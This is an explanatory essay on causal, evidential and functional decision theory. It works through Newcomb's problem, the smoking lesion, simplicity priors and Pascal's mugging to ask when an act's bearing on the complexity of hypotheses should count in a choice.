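# Causal, evidential and logical dependence in decision theory: when an action's effect on the complexity of hypotheses counts

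## Three decision rules and the simplicity prior

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose between acts when she is uncertain what the world is like. The usual method assigns a probability to each way the world might be, and a number to how well each act would turn out in each case. An act can make something more likely by causing it, and all sides agree that this should count in a choice. An act can also be a sign of something it does not cause, and philosophers have long disagreed over whether that should count too. The dispute takes an unusual form for a reasoner who thinks simpler hypotheses are more probable, because an act can then be a sign that the world is simple. A hypothesis here is a complete candidate account of how the world, or a sequence of observations, comes about.

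Suppose a charity asks a hundred people, each alone in a room, either to give ten dollars or to keep them. Anna is number fifty on the list but chooses last, after the other ninety-nine have sealed their answers in envelopes. She has seen the first forty-nine envelopes opened, and almost all of them held a gift, but she knows nothing about the fifty people after her on the list. Two accounts fit what she has seen. The short one says that nearly everybody on the list gives. The longer one adds a clause, which says that from number fifty onwards nearly everybody keeps the money. Anna thinks the short account more probable, as most people would, and she hopes it is true because the charity does good work. Giving her own ten dollars would be further evidence for the short account, but it would not change what anybody else chose. Whether that evidence gives her a reason to give depends on which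 of three decision rules she follows.

### The three rules

Each rule ranks acts by their average utility, weighted by probability. In the formulas, a is an act open to the agent and h is a hypothesis. P(h) is the probability she gives to h before she acts. P(h | a) is the probability she gives to h given that she does a, which equals P(h and a) divided by P(a). The utility u(a, h) measures how good things would be if she did a and h were true. Σ denotes a sum over all hypotheses h.

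An agent who follows causal decision theory (the causal rule) chooses the act with the best expected causal consequences, and holds fixed the probabilities of whatever the act does not cause. She values an act at

C(a) = Σ P(h) u(a, h)

She uses the same P(h) for every act, which only works if the hypotheses leave out what the act itself would bring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, and so doesn't study. His mistake is to treat passing as a settled state of the world when studying would make it more likely. A usable hypothesis for him would be "I pass if I study and fail if I don't". This is a small part of what the philosopher David Lewis called a dependency hypothesis, a full specification of how the things an agent cares about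 depend causally on her acts.

An agent who follows evidential decision theory (the evidential rule) chooses the act with the highest expected value conditional on her doing it:

E(a) = Σ P(h | a) u(a, h)

The weights can now depend on the act, even without causation. If somebody tosses a coin of unknown bias and gets heads, that is evidence that the next toss will also give heads, although one toss does not affect the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the contrast as one between efficacy and auspiciousness, or between an act that produces a good outcome and one that is good news. However, the formula cannot evaluate an act a that the agent is certain she will not do, because P(a) is then zero and P(h | a) is undefined.

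The functional rule is much younger. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed that an agent should regard her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, which takes in beliefs and goals and gives back an act. Other physical systems may compute the same function. An agent who follows functional decision theory therefore chooses as if she were setting the function's output everywhere that anything computes it:

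F(a) = Σ P(h ; f = a) u(a, h ; f = a)

Here f is her decision function. The "f = a" after the semicolon means that she calculates both the probability and the outcome supposing that f outputs a.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the supposition with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither influences the other, but anyone who imagines that the sum is something other than 7336 should imagine it for both displays. This relation is called logical dependence. Two facts follow from the output of the same computation, with no causal path from one to the other. Logical dependence is acausal, a term for any dependence or influence that does not run along a causal path from the act. It is also more than a correlation, such as both calculators happening to be pink, because one can imagine the first calculator in green without changing the second. The standard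 example with agents is a prisoner's dilemma between identical programs.

In most everyday decisions the choice of rule makes no difference. Yudkowsky and Soares show that the three sums are equal whenever the act itself causes all its correlations with the rest of the world, except the one with the decision function. The rules give different results when something correlates with the act for another reason, as the envelopes do in Anna's case.

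### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case of this sort is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor that was right about 99% of such choices in the past has already forecast hers. If it forecast that she would take only the opaque box, it put $1,000,000 in that box. Otherwise it left the box empty. The contents of both boxes are now fixed.

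| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The sum is over two hypotheses about the opaque box, "full" and "empty", and dollars can stand for utility. Under the evidential rule, the weights come from the predictor's record. If the agent takes one box, the opaque box is full with probability 0.99, so the value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. If she takes both, it is full with probability 0.01, and the value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so she takes one box.

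To apply the causal rule, let q be her probability that the opaque box is full. Her act does not cause the box's contents, so q is the same whether she takes one box or both. Taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more for every q. The table shows the same $1,000 difference in each column.

Functional decision theory again gives expected payoffs of $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, but for a different reason. To forecast the agent's choice well, the predictor must have had an accurate model of how she decides. She assumes that her decision function gives the same output in her own head and in that model, so if it outputs "one box", the box is very probably full. This reasoning does not require her choice to affect the past.

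Both camps accept that people who take one box tend to leave richer, which is the main argument for one-boxing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal theorists reply that Newcomb's problem is an unusual situation that rewards irrationality. They can grant that a rational person who saw the problem coming would cultivate a disposition to take one box, since the disposition would cause the predictor to fill that box. But they deny that taking one box is rational once the prediction has been made. They would say the same if the predictor were perfectly accurate, since the one-boxer would still have gained more by taking both.

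Yudkowsky and Soares concede that one can always invent a situation that rewards a bad rule. A predictor might pay only those who pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet. But Newcomb's predictor responds only to what an agent decides, not to how she decides, and any agent can output "one box". That seems a fair answer to the charge that the problem is rigged. It does not answer the causal theorist's simpler objection that, with the contents of the box held fixed, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. They reply that holding the prediction fixed while varying the choice is like imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 without the true sum changing. The two sides therefore disagree about what an agent may hold fixed when she imagines acting otherwise, and the payoff table cannot settle that disagreement.

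### The smoking lesion

The smoking lesion, a case due to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, shows that the functional and evidential rules are different, although Newcomb's problem alone might suggest they are the same. In an imaginary world, smoking doesn't harm the lungs, but a certain lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them a fatal cancer 99% of the time. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. The agent can't tell whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000.

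If smoking is a sure sign of the lesion, the evidential expected values are the same as in Newcomb's problem, namely $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking, so the evidential agent refrains. The causal agent smokes because her chance of cancer is the same either way. The functional agent also smokes. No part of the lesion computes her decision function or contains a model of it, so supposing that the function outputs "smoke" does not change the probability of the lesion. When Yudkowsky and Soares write the problem out in full, smoking is better by p × $1,000, where p is the probability that she has the lesion. The difference depends on p because they give the agent two possible decision functions, one for a person who loves smoking and one for a person who does not, and the smoking-lover's function controls her act only if she has the lesion.

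They offer a test to distinguish a predictor from a lesion. Suppose somebody offers a causal agent two binding contracts in advance, one to take a single box in Newcomb's problem and one never to smoke. She would sign the first because it would cause the predictor to fill the box, but she would turn down the second because it would not improve her chance of staying healthy. So the two problems differ by the causal agent's own standards.

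It is less clear how much the smoking lesion proves. The usual defence of the evidential rule supposes that the lesion works by producing a desire, a "tickle", which the agent can notice in herself. Once she notices it, she already has the bad news about the lesion, and lighting a cigarette gives her no further evidence. On this reading, evidential and causal agents both smoke. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) cites the philosopher Arif Ahmed's remark that an agent who can sense the tickle is not in a real smoking-lesion situation, where the two rules would recommend different actions. The paper then looks for another way a lesion could lead to smoking. The only one it finds is that the lesion might make people adopt a particular decision rule, which it calls absurd.

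*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) treats the smoking lesion as relatively uncontroversial and therefore uses it as a teaching example. Yudkowsky and Soares think it "badly confused", even though their own rule does well in it. They object that the agent has to choose without knowing her own desires. Worse, if she lives among evidential agents, none of them smoke, so the correlation she fears would not exist.

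They prefer a case in which self-knowledge does not help. An agent hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. A predictor known for honesty, who knows whether the rumour is true, writes to ask her for $1,000, but sends the letter only if one of two things is true: the house is sound and she will pay, or the house has termites and she will not. Once the letter arrives, paying is proof that the house is sound, so an evidential agent pays. Causal and functional agents do not, since neither the payment nor the decision function behind it affects whether the house has termites. The case separates the functional rule from the evidential one in the same way as the lesion case, but more cleanly.

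The functional rule requires supposing that a function has an output it cannot logically have. If a function outputs "one box" on some input, it does so by logical necessity, so it could not output "two boxes" on that input. The causal rule needs a map of what causes what, and there are established methods for drawing one from observation and experiment. The functional rule needs a map of logical dependence, and the formula for F(a) takes that map as given. Nobody had a comparable method for drawing it when Yudkowsky and Soares wrote, and they called this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Most people can work out the map for Newcomb's problem without a formal method, but this is much harder for hypotheses about the whole world.

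### Programs as hypotheses

So far P(h) has come from details given in the examples, such as a predictor's record or a rate of disease. No such data exist for hypotheses about the world at large, so a reasoner has to start from a prior, the probabilities she holds before any evidence. One proposal is to derive the prior from simplicity, measured by the length of a computer program.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare two numbers of a thousand digits each. One consists of random digits. The other is a row of nines, and the phrase "one thousand 9s in a row" describes it completely in twenty-five characters. The random number has no description much shorter than itself. To make this exact one replaces English with programs. Fix a universal machine, that is, a computer that can run any program, including programs that imitate other computers.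 The description length of an object x, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the machine produce x:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

U is the machine, p is a program, and U(p) is what the machine prints when it runs p. A hypothesis can be such a program, which might generate a whole history of the world or only the sequence of observations somebody wants to predict.

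A simplicity prior gives a hypothesis with a description of n bits a weight proportional to 2^-n. Each further bit halves the weight, so three extra bits cut it eightfold and ten extra bits cut it by a factor of 1,024. The number 2^-n is also a chance. If one feeds the machine a string of fair coin flips, 2^-n is the probability that the first n flips happen to spell out a given program of n bits. (The set-up must ensure that no program is the opening stretch of another, or the weights could add up to more than one.)

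Suppose the extra clause in Anna's longer account adds three bits. Both accounts predicted the forty-nine envelopes equally well, so before she acts the odds are still eight to one for the short account. If there are no other candidates, its probability is 8/9. Under the causal rule, she uses 8/9 whether she is considering giving or keeping. Under the evidential rule, she uses a probability above 8/9 for giving and below 8/9 for keeping. Under the functional rule, she must first ask whether the people after her on the list decide by the same computation as she does or merely resemble her in generosity, as two pink calculators resemble each other in color.

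The universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, who proposed it in 1964, is the simplicity prior over all the programs of a universal machine. Its use is to predict sequences. For a string of bits x one adds up the weights of all programs whose output is x or begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^-length(p), summed over every program p whose output begins with x

The sum counts each program only once, ignoring versions with unused bits added at the end. This sum, M(x), is the algorithmic probability of x. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes it as the chance that a machine fed with coin flips prints something that begins with x, and notes that M(x) is at least 2^-K(x), because the shortest program is one of the terms. Neth (2022) observes in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that a string can therefore gain weight from a shorter program or from a larger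 number of programs. The probability that a 1 follows x is M(x1) / M(x), where x1 is x with a 1 added. If x is ten zeros, it fits both a program that prints zeros for ever and one that prints ten zeros and then ones for ever. The second program is longer in most programming languages because it needs a counter, so the forecast favours another zero.

### Why adopt such a prior, and why not

The universal prior is appealing partly because it makes two old maxims exact. Occam's razor favours the simplest account that fits the evidence, and Epicurus advised keeping every account that fits. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that 2^-K respects both, since it favours short programs and rules out none. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, adds Bayes's rule so that evidence can shift the weights.

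A counting argument also gives the simplicity prior some support. If a reasoner spreads her probability over infinitely many programs, at most a hundred of them can have a probability of one per cent or more. Only finitely many programs are shorter than any given length, so very long programs must eventually get very little probability. This constraint is weaker than the simplicity prior. It does not imply the specific figure 2^-n, and a reasoner can still give the longer program in any particular pair the higher probability, as Anna would if she considered the account with the extra clause more likely.

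The mathematical guarantees are stronger. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, sets out the main ones for a weighted mixture of all computable ways of predicting. If some computable process, random or not, generates the data, the mixture's forecasts converge on the true probabilities with probability one. The second guarantee needs no assumption about the source of the data. It concerns logarithmic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what happened. If a predictor in the mixture has starting weight w, the mixture's total loss on any sequence exceeds that predictor's by at most −log w. With w = 2^-n and logarithms to base 2, the excess is at most n bits, so a reasoner who starts from the mixture never does much worse than a rival whose method is short to write down.

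Nobody can compute the mixture. Finding K(x) requires knowing which programs will ever print x, and no algorithm can determine in general whether a program will stop. So no algorithm computes K or the universal prior. Hilary Putnam published an argument in 1963 that shows the difficulty is not limited to this definition. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always choosing as the next bit one to which the predictor gave a probability of one half or less. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never learns it. Sterkenburg concludes that no computable method can be reliable for every computable pattern.

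Supporters of the prior answer that it is a standard to approximate. One can stop the search for short programs after a set time, penalize running time, or use an ordinary file compressor to estimate description length roughly. Rathmanner and Hutter compare the prior to perfect chess, which is also beyond any machine but still gives programmers a goal.

The choice of machine is a separate worry, and it may be the more serious one for a decision like Anna's. Description length depends on which operations are basic on the machine. Neth describes a "gruesome" machine on which ten zeros followed by ones has a shorter program than all zeros, so a reasoner using it expects the zeros to end. Rathmanner and Hutter note that for any string, some universal machine produces it from a single bit. They ask for a "natural" machine, one for which some agreed reference machine has a short translator, but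 they admit that picking the most natural reference machine is circular.

The standard defence is that any two universal machines can simulate each other. A translator of fixed length turns programs for one into programs for the other, so description lengths on the two machines never differ by more than a constant, and with enough shared data the forecasts almost surely converge. But the constant can be large. If the translator is 100 bits long, two reasoners' weights for the same hypothesis can differ by a factor of 2^100, and an account that is three bits shorter than another on one machine can easily be longer on the other. Convergence also requires waiting for data, and Anna has to choose before anybody opens the remaining envelopes.

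Neth argues that the two defences undercut each other. The convergence result holds for the exact priors, which nobody can compute. By Putnam's argument, every computable approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and these sequences may differ between approximations. Two reasoners with different approximations can then disagree forever, and may even move further apart as they see the same evidence. Requiring all approximations to exclude the same sequences would still rule out some computable patterns before any evidence came in, which the prior was meant to avoid.

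One can accept all of this and still use simplicity as a guide. Sterkenburg, who has reservations about the claim that Solomonoff's theory provides a foundation for Occam's razor, contrasts it with what he calls the Bayesian establishment view. In that view, a prior expresses assumptions about the world that nobody can justify absolutely, and rationality requires only that a reasoner keep her probabilities coherent and update them properly. The weight 2^-n is then one starting point among many, and someone who starts with other weights, or uses another machine, makes no mistake in reasoning.

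## What an action can and cannot change about complexity

Once Anna has settled on a universal machine, the description length of any string is a mathematical fact, like the number of primes below a thousand. Nothing she does, including giving ten dollars, can change it. She can only change what she knows about it. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, imagine two people who are instructed to write down a string of 1,000 bits and who both write the same one. The match suggests that they agreed on the string, until somebody notices that it is π in binary. The string always had a short program, so noticing this only corrects a wrong estimate of its complexity.

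An act cannot change the description length of a fixed string, so if an act seems to make the world simpler or more complex, something else must vary with it. The four candidates are the objects that come to exist, the hypothesis the act is evidence for, the output of a program, and the description that picks out an observer.

### Four things that can vary with an act

Suppose Anna can fill an empty disk with either a million zeros or the results of a million coin tosses. A short program can print the zeros, as with Rathmanner and Hutter's row of nines, but almost certainly no program much shorter than the coin-toss string can print that string. Fewer than 2^(1,000,000 − 20) programs are more than twenty bits shorter than the coin-toss string, so the chance that any of them prints it is below one in a million. Anna's act causes one of the two strings to be on the disk, but it doesn't change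 the description length of either.

The complexity of an object also differs from the complexity of the world that contains it. If the laws of nature and the starting conditions determine how the coins land, a program that generates all of history needs no extra bits for the disk.

An act can also be evidence about which hypothesis is true. Anna's gift, for example, is evidence for the short account of the charity's list. The other account is three bits longer whatever she does, and only P(h | a) differs between her acts.

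Algorithmic probability, M(x), is harder to classify. On a fixed machine, it is also a mathematical fact. But suppose one of the programs in the sum is 40 bits long, simulates a world that contains Anna, and prints 1 if she gives the money and 0 if she keeps it. The program adds 2^-40 to either M(1) or M(0), and the same computation determines both her choice and which of the two increases, so M(1) depends logically on her choice. Her action has no causal effect on an abstract program, so under the causal rule she treats M(1) as a fixed number that she does not know.

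Finally, an act can change the length of the shortest description that picks out a particular observer. Singling out one of a billion identical rooms by number takes about thirty bits. If only one occupant puts a lamp in her window, a program that searches for the lamp may be shorter than one that specifies her room number. She causes the lamp to be there, just as Anna causes the contents of the disk. Whether a shorter description gives an observer more weight is a separate question.

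### Complexity as probability and complexity as value

After identifying what varies, one has to find where complexity enters the calculation. It can affect how probable something is, or it can be part of what the agent values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of the causal formula, due to Skyrms, that separates the two. With h for a full account of the factors outside the agent's influence, and c for the factors she may influence, it reads

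C(a) = Σ P(h) Σ P(c | h and a) u(a, h, c)

where the first sum is over h and the second over c. The weight P(h) is the same for every act, while everything inside the second sum can vary. An effect on complexity therefore counts under the causal rule if the act causes something whose complexity the agent cares about. It does not count if it could enter only as a change in P(h).

Suppose a buyer who needs random data offers Anna a dollar for every thousand bits in the description length of her disk's contents. The coin tosses are then worth about $1,000 and the zeros almost nothing. That difference is in the utilities, so a causal agent tosses the coins. Now suppose there is no buyer, but Anna believes that people who fill disks with zeros tend to live in worlds with simple laws, and she would like to live in one. A causal agent uses the same probability for simple laws when calculating the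 expected utility of each option, so the value she attaches to them cancels.

Causal theorists describe what stays fixed in different terms. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow explains that Skyrms held fixed the factors outside the agent's influence, while Lewis built his dependency hypotheses out of statements about what the chances would be if the agent chose each act. Gallow proves that the two calculations agree under certain assumptions about chance and evidence. More recent "interventionist" versions hold everything fixed except the choice and whatever it causally influences. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment evaluates an act using possible worlds that match the actual one in all the facts the decision does not causally affect. On all of these accounts, an action does not causally affect the length of a program, so the disagreement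 makes no difference here.

### The button

A forum debate about Pascal's mugging produced a good test case. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside the world to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The carets stand for repeated powers. 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of that many threes, each the exponent of the one below it. 3^^^^3 is far larger still, but a very short program can compute it. As Yudkowsky notes in *Pascal's Muggle*, twenty extra bits of complexity make a hypothesis only about a million times less probable. The size of the threat can therefore grow much faster than its probability shrinks, so the threat dominates the expected value.

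Komponisto's forum post *A Thought on Pascal's Mugging* suggests solving the problem by making utility grow only with a scenario's complexity, not in proportion to the number of people in it. If a scenario worth N units of utility, good or bad, always takes at least N bits to describe, its prior weight is at most about 2^-N. The expected loss from a threat of that size is then at most about N × 2^-N. This bound is about 0.00002 when N is 20, and it keeps shrinking as N grows.

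Wei Dai first objected that a program could search through all scenarios until it found one to which a given brain assigns a utility of minus 3^^^^3. Such a scenario could not be much more complex than the brain and the number together. Komponisto answered that the search would fail, because no brain can compute a utility that depends on description length. Dai accepted this and offered another case.

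A stranger tells an agent that she lives in a simulation, and that another simulation outside it contains 3^^^^3 identical copies of a utopian planet and as many copies of a less utopian but still pleasant one. If she presses a button, X of the utopian planets will become copies of the less utopian one, where X is a random number with 10^100 digits. A complete description of that other simulation now needs only the two planets and the number 3^^^^3. After the button is pressed, it would also need X, which no short program prints. Dai asked how much komponisto would pay to press the button or to stop it from being pressed.

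Komponisto replied that more downgrades are worse, whatever they do to complexity, because complexity only sets an upper limit on utility. That avoids the odd conclusion that pressing is good because the result is intricate. But the limit also caps the loss from pressing, which is awkward because the number of planets made worse has 10^100 digits. The original simulation has a short description apart from its two planets, so its utility cannot be much more than the complexity of those planets. Since both kinds of planet are good, pressing cannot lose more than that utility.

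One can also work through the button without komponisto's limit. Begin with complexity as a value. A participant in the debate thought that complexity should be a terminal value, meaning something good in itself. Suppose the agent agrees and gives each bit of complexity a value v. Let B be the number of bits that X adds, D the loss from the downgraded planets, and p her probability that the button works as described. Pressing is then better than not pressing by

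p × (v × B − D)

She causes the extra complexity just as she causes the damage, so both count under the causal rule, and she presses if v × B is larger than D. An agent who prefers simple worlds has a negative v and would pay to keep people away from the button. The evidential and functional rules give the same answer as the causal rule as long as pressing is not a sign of anything else and nothing else computes her decision.

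Another participant thought complexity relevant to the mugging only because more complex claims are less probable. Even on this view, the agent can't ignore the consequences of pressing merely because the resulting world takes an enormous number of extra digits to describe. A simplicity prior gives practically no weight to a world with a particular X, roughly 10^-(10^100), but there are nearly 10^(10^100) numbers of that length, so their combined weight is not especially small. Similarly, any exact sequence of a million coin tosses has a probability of 2^-1,000,000, but that doesn't make it unlikely that the tosses will happen. The agent may well doubt the stranger's story, but that doubt belongs in p, which is the same whether she presses or not.

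Complexity can still matter through the probabilities if pressing the button is evidence about the agent's own world. Suppose she is considering two hypotheses about that world. On the shorter one, people leave strange buttons alone. The longer one needs ten more bits for a clause that makes them press, so the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of the shorter one. The shorter hypothesis also implies that wars are rare, which is worth 100 units to her, so it adds about 99.9 units to the causal value of both pressing and not pressing. A causal agent can ignore this contribution because it is the same for both actions, but an evidential agent can't, because pressing would make the longer hypothesis more probable.

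### When the weights express concern

These calculations treat the weights as probabilities, but measure can also be read as a degree of concern. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai suggests that the weights on possible worlds might be beliefs about which world is real, or about which of many real worlds one is in. They might also express how real each world is, or how much one cares about it. Dai leans towards the last reading, because any prior contains some arbitrary information, such as the choice of universal machine, and an arbitrary value is less troubling than an arbitrary belief.

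On that reading, an agent might hope to make a bad world matter less by making it more complex, but this fails for the same reason as the argument about X. If she wrote the results of twenty coin tosses on a disk, she would add about twenty bits to the description of her world's history, and all the misery in it would seem to count about a millionth as much. But if all possible worlds are real, the tosses lead to about a million histories, each with about a millionth of the weight, so the total is unchanged. Copying out a complicated book would not help either, because a world that already contains the book needs hardly any extra bits for another copy.

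An agent could care about the complexity of the one actual history. She would then have a preference about outcomes, like the agent who values each bit at v, so the causal rule would count whatever complexity she caused.

### Shared information and common causes

The bits one saves on a second copy of the book are also a clue to where the copy came from. Janzing and Schölkopf built a theory of causal inference on this idea. They define the algorithmic mutual information of two strings as

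I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)

where K(x, y) is the length of the shortest program that prints both, and the equation holds up to a constant that does not depend on the strings. If two disks hold the same million coin tosses, each takes about a million bits to describe, and so does the pair. They therefore share about a million bits, and somebody has probably copied one disk from the other or both from a third. Two disks full of zeros share only the few bits that describe the zeros, so the match is no evidence of copying. The two people who wrote down π are in the same position.

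Ordinary causal inference uses repeated observations. It relies on the causal Markov condition: once one knows the direct causes of something, the things it does not affect carry no further information about it. Janzing and Schölkopf replace statistical information with the algorithmic kind, so that the condition also applies to single objects, such as two similar texts. The algorithmic Markov condition is

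I(x : n | c*) ≈ 0

Here n describes everything that x does not affect, and c* is the shortest description of the direct causes of x. Given c*, knowing n does not help compress x further. So if two objects share significantly more than zero bits of information, either one influenced the other or something else influenced both.

They derive the condition from a model in which a short program computes each object from its direct causes and an input of its own. They make the substantial assumption that these inputs share no information with each other, and they maintain it by adding causes where necessary. They infer a further causal link when two objects arise by the same complicated rule, as when one engineer has designed two machines, because the match needs an explanation.

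Whether shared information suggests a connection also depends on background knowledge. The genomes of two unrelated people share a great deal of information because both people are human, and only what they share beyond that suggests a closer relationship. Since no algorithm computes K, nobody can prove in general that two strings do or do not share information, so in practice researchers use substitutes such as compression programs for genetic sequences. *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory* (2009) uses the framework to justify an existing statistical method that had given encouraging results on real data.

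It would be a mistake to conclude that an agent influences whatever shares information with her act. Suppose everybody on the charity's list fills in a questionnaire with a thousand yes-or-no questions, and Anna's answers share hundreds of bits with those of a stranger on the list. It turns out that they went to the same school, which taught detailed views on charity. The school is a common cause. Given a full description of what it taught, Anna's answers say nothing more about the stranger's. If she changes an answer now, she does not change what the school taught, so she does not change the stranger's answers either. An evidential agent who did not know what the school taught could still treat her own answer as news about it. (The example needs a long questionnaire because the equations hold only up to a constant. A single yes or no is one bit, which is too little for the condition to imply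 anything.)

Shared information is no substitute for logical dependence either. Two machines that compute π are related in the same way as the two calculators, yet their digits share very few bits of information and the machines may have no common past. A functional agent cares about both two copies of a long decision program and two agents who separately arrived at the same simple rule, but someone looking only for shared information would miss the second case.

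The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has tried to build a decision theory on the algorithmic Markov condition. He replaces description length with a more general measure of simplicity, which may differ between individuals, and infers a common cause wherever two properties make each other simpler to describe. He then considers all the versions of an individual across possible universes, and looks for the simplest property that would be causal, in this sense, for their living in desirable universes. Goertzel grants that this does not exactly tell anyone what to decide in a given situation. He suspects that the mathematics would lead to something close to updateless decision theory, which is related to the functional rule and has an agent never revise her original weights on universes, but he has not worked it out. The proposal is an informal sketch, and it has an obvious gap, because acquiring a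 property need not help bring about a desirable universe if the two have a common cause.

### A checklist

For a new case, one can work through these questions in order.

1. Which string or hypothesis is the description length about, and on which machine? If the answer is the same for every act, the description length does not vary.
2. What does vary with the act: an object in the world, the evidence for a hypothesis, the output of a program, or the description that picks out an observer?
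3. Does complexity enter through a probability, through a utility, or both? An agent who likes simple worlds and also thinks them probable has to keep the two apart.
4. Is there a causal path from the act to the thing whose complexity she values? If so, the causal rule counts the effect.
5. If there is no such path, does the connection come from a common cause or from a shared computation? Under the causal rule neither counts. *Cheating Death in Damascus* argues that the dependency hypotheses of causal theory are "systematically impoverished", and an agent who agrees will want hers to include what her decision function outputs elsewhere.

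## Calculating with the causal rule: why the weights of hypotheses stay fixed

Suppose Anna has narrowed the possible accounts of her world to two. Hypothesis S takes 10 bits to describe and hypothesis C takes 13. A simplicity prior therefore gives S probability 8/9 and C probability 1/9, the same as for the two accounts of the charity's list. A sealed box in her house holds a prize worth 100 units of utility if S is true and is empty if C is true. Anna will receive the contents tomorrow whatever she does. Today she has to choose between act A, which lowers her utility by 10 units, and act B, which doesn't lower it.

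B looks like the obvious choice, but which hypothesis is true affects how people choose. They grow up with a background disposition that makes them 90% likely to choose A if S is true and only 10% likely if C is true. Anna can't tell by introspection which disposition she has, and neither act affects the disposition, the box or which hypothesis is true. Her payoffs are as follows.

| | S true (probability 8/9) | C true (probability 1/9) |
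|---|---|---|
| Act A | 90 | −10 |
| Act B | 100 | 0 |

Under the causal rule she uses the same two weights for both acts. (C alone names the hypothesis, while C(A) and C(B) are causal values.)

C(A) = 8/9 × 90 + 1/9 × (−10) = 78.9

C(B) = 8/9 × 100 + 1/9 × 0 = 88.9

So Anna chooses B. If w is the probability of S, then C(A) is 90w − 10(1 − w), or 100w − 10, and C(B) is 100w. B is better by 10 for every w, so she would choose it whichever universal machine is used to set the weights.

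A fixed weight can still determine which act is better. Suppose A also brings a bonus of 15 if S is true. A is then worth 5 more than B under S and 10 less under C, so A is better when 5w > 10(1 − w), or w > 2/3. With w at 8/9, Anna should choose A, which has an expected advantage of about 3.3 over B. On a machine where S takes 13 bits and C takes 10, w is 1/9 and she should choose B. The length of each hypothesis therefore matters to a causal agent, but she uses the same weights whichever act she is considering.

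### Dependency hypotheses

Lewis's dependency hypotheses help to explain why the figures of 90% and 10% did not appear in either sum. For Anna's purposes, S amounts to "I end up with 90 if I choose A and 100 if I choose B", and C amounts to "I end up with −10 if I choose A and 0 if I choose B". If her act could influence which of these statements was true, both would leave out part of how her payoff depends on what she does, and only a fuller statement that included that part would be a dependency hypothesis. An act therefore can't cause one dependency hypothesis to be true rather than another, and a causal agent has no reason to change the hypotheses' weights from act to act. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, adds that such an agent treats information about her acts as irrelevant to the choice, except where it indicates what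 those acts are likely to cause.

An earlier proposal led to the same weights. In a 1972 letter to Lewis, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker suggested using the probabilities of conditionals such as "if I chose A, S would be true". Since choosing A does not cause S, this conditional is as probable as S, and so is the corresponding one about B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why some theorists wanted to avoid such conditionals. If a coin stays in Anna's pocket, it may be neither true nor false that it would have landed heads if she had tossed it. The probabilities of the conditionals about heads and tails may then not add up to one.

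Joyce also developed a version that works with whole possible worlds. To suppose that she chooses A, Anna moves the probability of every world where she chooses B to nearby worlds where she chooses A, and causal relations determine which worlds receive it. Her choice does not cause S or C, so probability never moves from an S world to a C world or the reverse.

| World | Before supposing anything | Supposing A | Supposing B |
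|---|---|---|---|
| S true, she chooses A | 0.800 | 0.889 | 0 |
| S true, she chooses B | 0.089 | 0 | 0.889 |
| C true, she chooses A | 0.011 | 0.111 | 0 |
| C true, she chooses B | 0.100 | 0 | 0.111 |

The two S rows add up to 8/9 in every column. If Anna conditioned on A instead, she would delete the B worlds and scale up the rest. S would gain weight, because deleting them removes 90% of C's weight but only 10% of S's.

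### Acts as interventions

A second tradition, which owes much to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, represents causes as arrows in a graph. In Anna's case an arrow runs from the hypothesis to her act, because of the disposition, and two more run from the hypothesis and the act to her payoff. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, analyse a graph of exactly this shape, with a hidden state of the environment in place of the hypothesis. If e is the payoff, the joint probability splits into one factor for each item in the graph:

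P(h, a, e) = P(h) P(a | h) P(e | h, a)

To intervene on the act is to set it from outside, so that its usual causes no longer matter. Pearl's do-operator removes the factor P(a | h) and leaves the others as they were. Summing over the hypotheses then gives

P(e | do(a)) = Σ P(h) P(e | h, a)

The causal formula uses P(h) where the evidential formula uses P(h | a). The 90% and 10% enter the joint probability only through P(a | h), and intervening removes that factor. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the intervention operator as preserving the correlations that the act causes and removing all others.

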